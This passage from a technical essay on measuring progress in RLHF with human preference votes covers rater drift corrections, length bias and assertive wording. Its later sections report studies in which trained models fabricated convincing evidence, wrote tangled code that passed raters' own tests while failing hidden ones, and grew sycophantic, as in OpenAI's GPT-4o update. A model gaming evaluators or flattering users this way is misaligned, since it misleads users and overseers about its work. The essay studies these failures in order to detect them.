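If the anchor's result changes between batches, a developer can try to adjust the other results. Suppose the anchor compares an outside model with the starting model, and raters prefer the outside model 60% of the time in the first batch and 55% in the second. In the second batch, they also prefer a later checkpoint to the starting model 66% of the time. If raters have come to like the starting model's responses more, the checkpoint's win rate is lower than it would have been by the first batch's standard.

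The correction uses log odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model adds and subtracts scores:

- The anchor fell from ln(60/40) = 0.405 to ln(55/45) = 0.201, a drop of 0.204.
- The later checkpoint's result is ln(66/34) = 0.663.
- Adding the drop back gives 0.867, or a win rate of about 70%.

However, the fall may be due to chance. With 400 independent votes per batch, the difference between the two anchor win rates has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a 5-point fall is about 1.4 standard errors. Even if the raters had not changed, a shift at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time.

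The correction adds the anchor's chance error to the result. Suppose an earlier checkpoint beat the starting model 62% of the time in the first batch, and that each of these comparisons also had 400 votes:

| | Gain from earlier to later checkpoint | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 30 Elo points | 26 |
| With correction | 66 Elo points | 36 |

The correction more than doubles the estimated progress and makes it less precise. It reduces the expected error only if the true drift is larger than the anchor's chance error, which is about 25 Elo points here. The observed shift is 36 points, but some of that is probably chance. Since the squares of drift and chance error add, the best guess at the true drift is √(36² − 25²), or about 26 points. This is close to the chance error, so the expected error is about the same with or without the correction.

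A partial correction is often more sensible. If drift in this project is typically about as large as the anchor's chance error, the best estimate applies half the correction, which gives a win rate of 68%. More anchor votes would help, but an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would require about 1,500 per batch. Running the same anchor in every batch uses votes more efficiently. If ten batches of 400 votes show a steady decline, fitting a line through all ten estimates the total change with a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 points when using only two batches.

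### When drift does not move all pairs alike

The correction assumes that drift moves every model by the same amount relative to the starting model. This is reasonable if raters have changed their opinion of the starting model, but other changes could produce the same fall in the anchor and call for different corrections:

| Reason the anchor fell | Later checkpoint's win rate by the earlier standard |
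|---|---|
| Chance | 66% |
| Raters like the starting model more | 70% |
| Raters like only the outside model less | 66% |
| Raters make more random errors | 82% |

In the last case, random errors have halved the outside model's lead over 50%, from 10 points to 5. They would also have halved the checkpoint's lead, from 32 points to the observed 16.

A second anchor can help tell these cases apart. Suppose another outside model used to beat the starting model exactly half the time. This win rate will fall to about 45% if raters now like the starting model more, but will stay at 50% if they only make more random errors. The developer needs enough votes on both anchors to see the difference.

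Changed instructions are especially likely to affect ratings of the anchor and the checkpoints differently. According to *Constitutional AI*, the rule against evasiveness raised one policy's rating and lowered another's. An anchor based on either policy would have given the wrong correction for the other. An anchor can correct for changes in the prompts that raters write only if raters choose the same kinds of topics for the anchor as for the checkpoints.

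### Choosing a remedy

The most effective remedy is to have the same raters judge old and new checkpoints in the same batch, in random order. New raters, fatigue, and changes in instructions or expectations then affect votes on both checkpoints. Direct comparisons work best because the same person sees both responses at once. Bai and colleagues did something similar in the last phase of their project, when they often deployed several policies at once and used the comparisons to monitor progress. This adds little rating work if the developer keeps only a few old checkpoints in each batch.

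Hidden repeats measure drift more efficiently than new votes on an anchor because each rater's choice is compared with their own earlier one. If raters change their choice on 20% of 400 repeated comparisons, the standard error of the overall shift is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for two separate sets of 400 votes. A 5-point shift would be 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.4. But raters may remember striking examples, and repeats can't measure drift for people who joined later or have left.

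Raters who work on more than one batch help show whether drift comes from newcomers. Suppose the anchor falls from 60% to 55%, and returning raters cast half the votes in the second batch. If they still prefer the outside model 60% of the time and newcomers prefer it 50% of the time, the change in raters explains the fall. If both groups prefer it 55% of the time, the cause is probably something that affected everyone. With 200 votes from each group, the 10-point difference is only about two standard errors, so small teams can rarely settle the question in one batch.

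Keeping the instructions fixed removes one cause of change in how raters judge without extra work, but not the others. It can also preserve a bad rule, such as one that rewards evasive answers. When a developer needs new instructions, it can randomly assign half the raters to each version for one batch to measure how much the change affects each checkpoint's ratings.

A statistical model can combine these sources of evidence. For comparisons with a fixed starting model, one simple version is

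log odds of preferring checkpoint X = θ_X + b_r + c_t,

where θ_X is the checkpoint's lead, b_r is rater r's general leaning for or against the starting model, and c_t is the shift in batch t. The model can adjust for a batch in which unusually harsh or generous people cast most of the votes. It also pools the evidence from all anchors, so a noisy result for one of them has less influence.

No such model can replace a missing link between batches. If only new people judge only a new checkpoint in September, raising θ_X by 0.2 and lowering c_t by 0.2 gives the same predictions, so the checkpoint's quality cannot be separated from the raters' harshness. An anchor or an old checkpoint supplies the link, but overlapping raters do so only if their own leanings have stayed the same. The formula also assumes that a batch shifts all checkpoints equally, and a developer who suspects otherwise needs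 a more complicated model and many more votes.

### Why new votes cannot repair an old series

Judging checkpoints together removes most rater drift from the comparison, but the result still reflects the raters' standards at the time. If raters in September prefer the later checkpoint to the early one 58% of the time, raters in March might have preferred it less often, or not at all. Tiredness and random errors no longer favor either checkpoint, but they still make the lead look smaller.

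New votes can't correct a series of win rates that a developer has already published. Each figure came from particular raters working under particular instructions, and those raters could not have judged checkpoints that did not yet exist. If September raters give the March checkpoint a win rate of 62% and March raters gave it 58%, the difference may reflect chance, drift or different prompts, and it doesn't show how much to adjust the figures for the months between.

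The developer can instead have the same raters evaluate all the checkpoints at the same time. This requires the saved checkpoints, or at least their stored responses to a fixed set of prompts. Live conversations require the checkpoints themselves, because the raters' next messages depend on what the model has just written. Outsiders usually have neither the checkpoints nor the responses, so they can't tell how much of a published rise in scores came from changes in the raters.

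## When raters prefer the worse answer

Even a fair comparison, with plenty of votes from a stable team, only measures which responses raters prefer, and that is a proxy for quality. Raters can miss errors or like features that don't make a response more useful, so a policy trained on their choices can win more votes without getting better.

Gao and colleagues treat the gap between raters' labels and what people actually want as a separate problem from overoptimization of the reward model. They say the main limitation of their simulation is that it doesn't capture this gap. One of their examples is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

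### Why more votes do not help

Suppose raters judge whether each answer is correct. The share they approve is

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f,

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f is the share of wrong answers they approve, or the false positive rate.

If half of a checkpoint's answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of those and 40% of the wrong ones, approval is 55%. If a later checkpoint is equally accurate but more persuasive, and raters approve 65% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 67.5%. Collecting 40,000 votes instead of 400 would reduce the margin of error from 4.6 percentage points to 0.5, but the estimate would still be about 67.5%.

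Pooling several raters' votes can make up for random errors, but it can also strengthen a bias the raters share, because their individual errors cancel and the bias remains. Data from Stiennon and colleagues offer limited evidence of this. When both summaries came from their largest policy trained on feedback, single raters chose the longer one 55.8% of the time, while the majority of a group chose it 80% of the time. The second figure comes from only about 20 pairs, and the effect was small or absent for summaries from two other models.

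### Length

The summarization policies learned to write longer summaries because raters preferred them. To estimate how much of the improvement came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from which policies wrote the two summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length.

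Adjusting for summary length lowered the win rates of models trained on feedback by about 5 percentage points. Raters would still have preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, which lowers its lead from roughly 147 Elo points to 108. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and a supervised model of the same size.

Some of that third reflects real quality rather than bias. A longer summary can cover more of a post, and coverage is part of quality, so adjusting for length removes that benefit along with any preference for length itself.

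In a test on news articles, raters gave an article's first three sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summary. The opening sentences were 50% longer, and at equal length the estimated gap shrank from 0.69 to 0.14. The researchers suspected a mistake and reviewed 143 of the judgments. In the 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably.

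### Confident wording

Factual errors are a clearer case, because a false statement is a fault whether or not the rater notices it. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although clicking the links would have exposed the problem. The paper doesn't say how many times this happened, so we can't tell how much it affected win rates.

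Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured the effect of confident wording. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, and asked raters to mark errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

| Style of answer | According to raters | According to the researchers |
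|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, the style in which the researchers found the most. A checkpoint that had only become more assertive would therefore look more accurate to raters. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the true error rates may not differ between styles as much as they do in the table. But the gap between raters and researchers on assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

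Assertiveness also correlated with raters' overall scores, at 0.68. This could mean that raters reward assertiveness or that better answers sound more assertive. For a given quality score, a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF was more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models also differed in many other ways.

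### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both approval and correctness before and after training. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In the question task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice.
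- In the programming task, another model of that size wrote a program. It counted as correct only if it passed every test in the dataset, which averaged 34 per problem.

The researchers trained two versions of the question model, one with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

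Thirty-five raters judged answers in the question task, with three minutes per answer and access to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run them on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced an answer. They judged each model on 250 questions per task.

Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in every case:

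| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In programming, approval and raters' error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed exactly the same, wrong programs must account for the whole rise in approval. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time, and the same arithmetic implies that they also rejected more correct answers than before.

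The false positive rates are based on about 100 questions per task that both models got wrong. If the judgments are independent, the increases are between 2.7 and 3.5 standard errors. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the question raters and nine of the ten programming raters. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increases, because raters used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

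Training had made the answers harder to judge. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so raters had to rely on a few tests of their own. One of its programs passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clear.

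Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the effect.

### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and argue that major bugs may have caused much of the effect. During training on the question task, the policy saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

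To test this, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

With the newer model and the reasoning kept but the passage withheld again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, while the other changes were enough to prevent the decline.

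The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were part of the design, because people checking answers in practice also have limited information, but their paper does not mention the limits.

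The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads raters this much, but not the evidence about raters. The people in the study saw the full passage and still approved more wrong answers after training, so a developer who relied on their approval would have reported progress that had not happened. A developer can introduce a bug like this by accident and would not discover it from approval alone.

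The study's raters judged one answer at a time, so the study also doesn't show what would have happened in a side-by-side comparison. Seeing two answers that disagree might have prompted the raters to look more closely.

In a different setup, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that the share of responses earning the top satisfaction rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. On the same benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it tracked also became more common.

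### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users may reward sycophancy, the fault of telling them what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. For example, if 10% of all the starting model's responses are sycophantic but 20% of its highest-scoring ones are, training that favors high scores will push the overall share toward 20%.

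OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two accounts, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It also sets out the evidence available before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behavior |
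| A/B tests on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

Only the experts gave any warning, and it was vague. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called the release the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

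The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward agreement, testing on new users does not remove that bias. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

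OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer optional trials to users willing to give direct feedback and to put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction.

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its experts. He is clearly right in hindsight, but his point is harder to turn into a rule because OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A dedicated test for sycophancy would have let the experts confirm or rule it out as the reason for their unease.

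### Remedies

Expert raters with more time may catch more errors. In the study of assertive wording, the researchers found factual errors in 11 times as many assertive answers as ordinary raters did. Time probably matters too, since reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes and Wen's raters had three. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their study can't show how much either would help. Experts can also disagree with each other, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, points out.

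Training ordinary raters may achieve some of the same benefit. In a project that preceded Stiennon and colleagues' work, raters approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters more closely, which brought the raters' choices much closer to the researchers' own. When experts are too expensive to judge everything, a developer can have them judge a small random sample and use it to correct the ordinary raters' win rate, just as human votes can correct a model judge.

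Checking answers against known truth gives the most direct evidence, because a developer can report correctness beside approval and see whether they rise together. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct, is also worth tracking. Detecting an increase from 30% to 48% takes about 110 wrong answers from each checkpoint. The comparison should use questions that both checkpoints got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, because a better checkpoint's remaining errors may be on harder questions, where raters would do worse anyway.

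Many requests have no answer key. Planting errors in responses to see whether raters notice them is only a partial substitute, because planted errors may be easier to spot than those that survive training. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but little better than chance on programs from their own model.

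Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries separately for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on human feedback beat the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. This is good evidence that appeal alone did not produce the higher win rates, because raters could check each summary against the original post.

Separate questions help much less when checking takes work. Hosking and colleagues asked about factual errors separately and told raters to use Wikipedia or Google, but the raters missed most of the errors. Their general impression of an answer also affected their judgments of its accuracy. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, raters marked it as less factual, although its statements were no less true.

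The questions can also change the overall vote. Raters who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. A developer who adds such questions partway through a run should therefore expect win rates to shift at that point.

The length-control regression takes little compute and needs no new votes, so a developer can easily report win rates with and without it. If a checkpoint's lead disappears at equal length, it is worth having experts check whether the extra text is useful. The method is less reliable when one checkpoint nearly always writes more, because few pairs are then of similar length. It also corrects only for the features a developer measures, so a length-controlled win rate can still reward confident mistakes.

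Models can help raters by breaking a task into parts, writing tests, criticizing an answer or debating one another. Tests seem especially promising for programming, where raters wrote only a few simple ones and the dataset's larger set of tests exposed the errors. But according to Wen and colleagues, most research on assisted raters had not checked whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that finds only obvious mistakes could make raters more confident in the most misleading answers. A developer can check for this by giving half the raters the assistant on questions with known answers and comparing the two groups' false positive rates.

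### When taste is the goal

For some requests, the user's preference is the right measure. If someone asks for a funnier toast or a warmer letter, there is no separate correct answer that could override their choice. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have its greatest advantage in such cases, where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express through choices but hard to turn into rules. Correcting for length or assertiveness could then remove the qualities the user wanted.

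Even so, the developer has to decide whose taste counts and when to ask. OpenAI noted that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Offering both styles might serve them better than choosing the checkpoint with the higher win rate. Users may also tire of flattery they enjoyed at first, so their preference after a month of use can differ from their vote on a single response.

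Many requests involve both taste and fact. A traveler is the best judge of whether an itinerary is too busy, but can't tell from reading it whether the museum is open on Mondays. Raters' preferences can settle whether the pace is right, but somebody has to check the opening hours.
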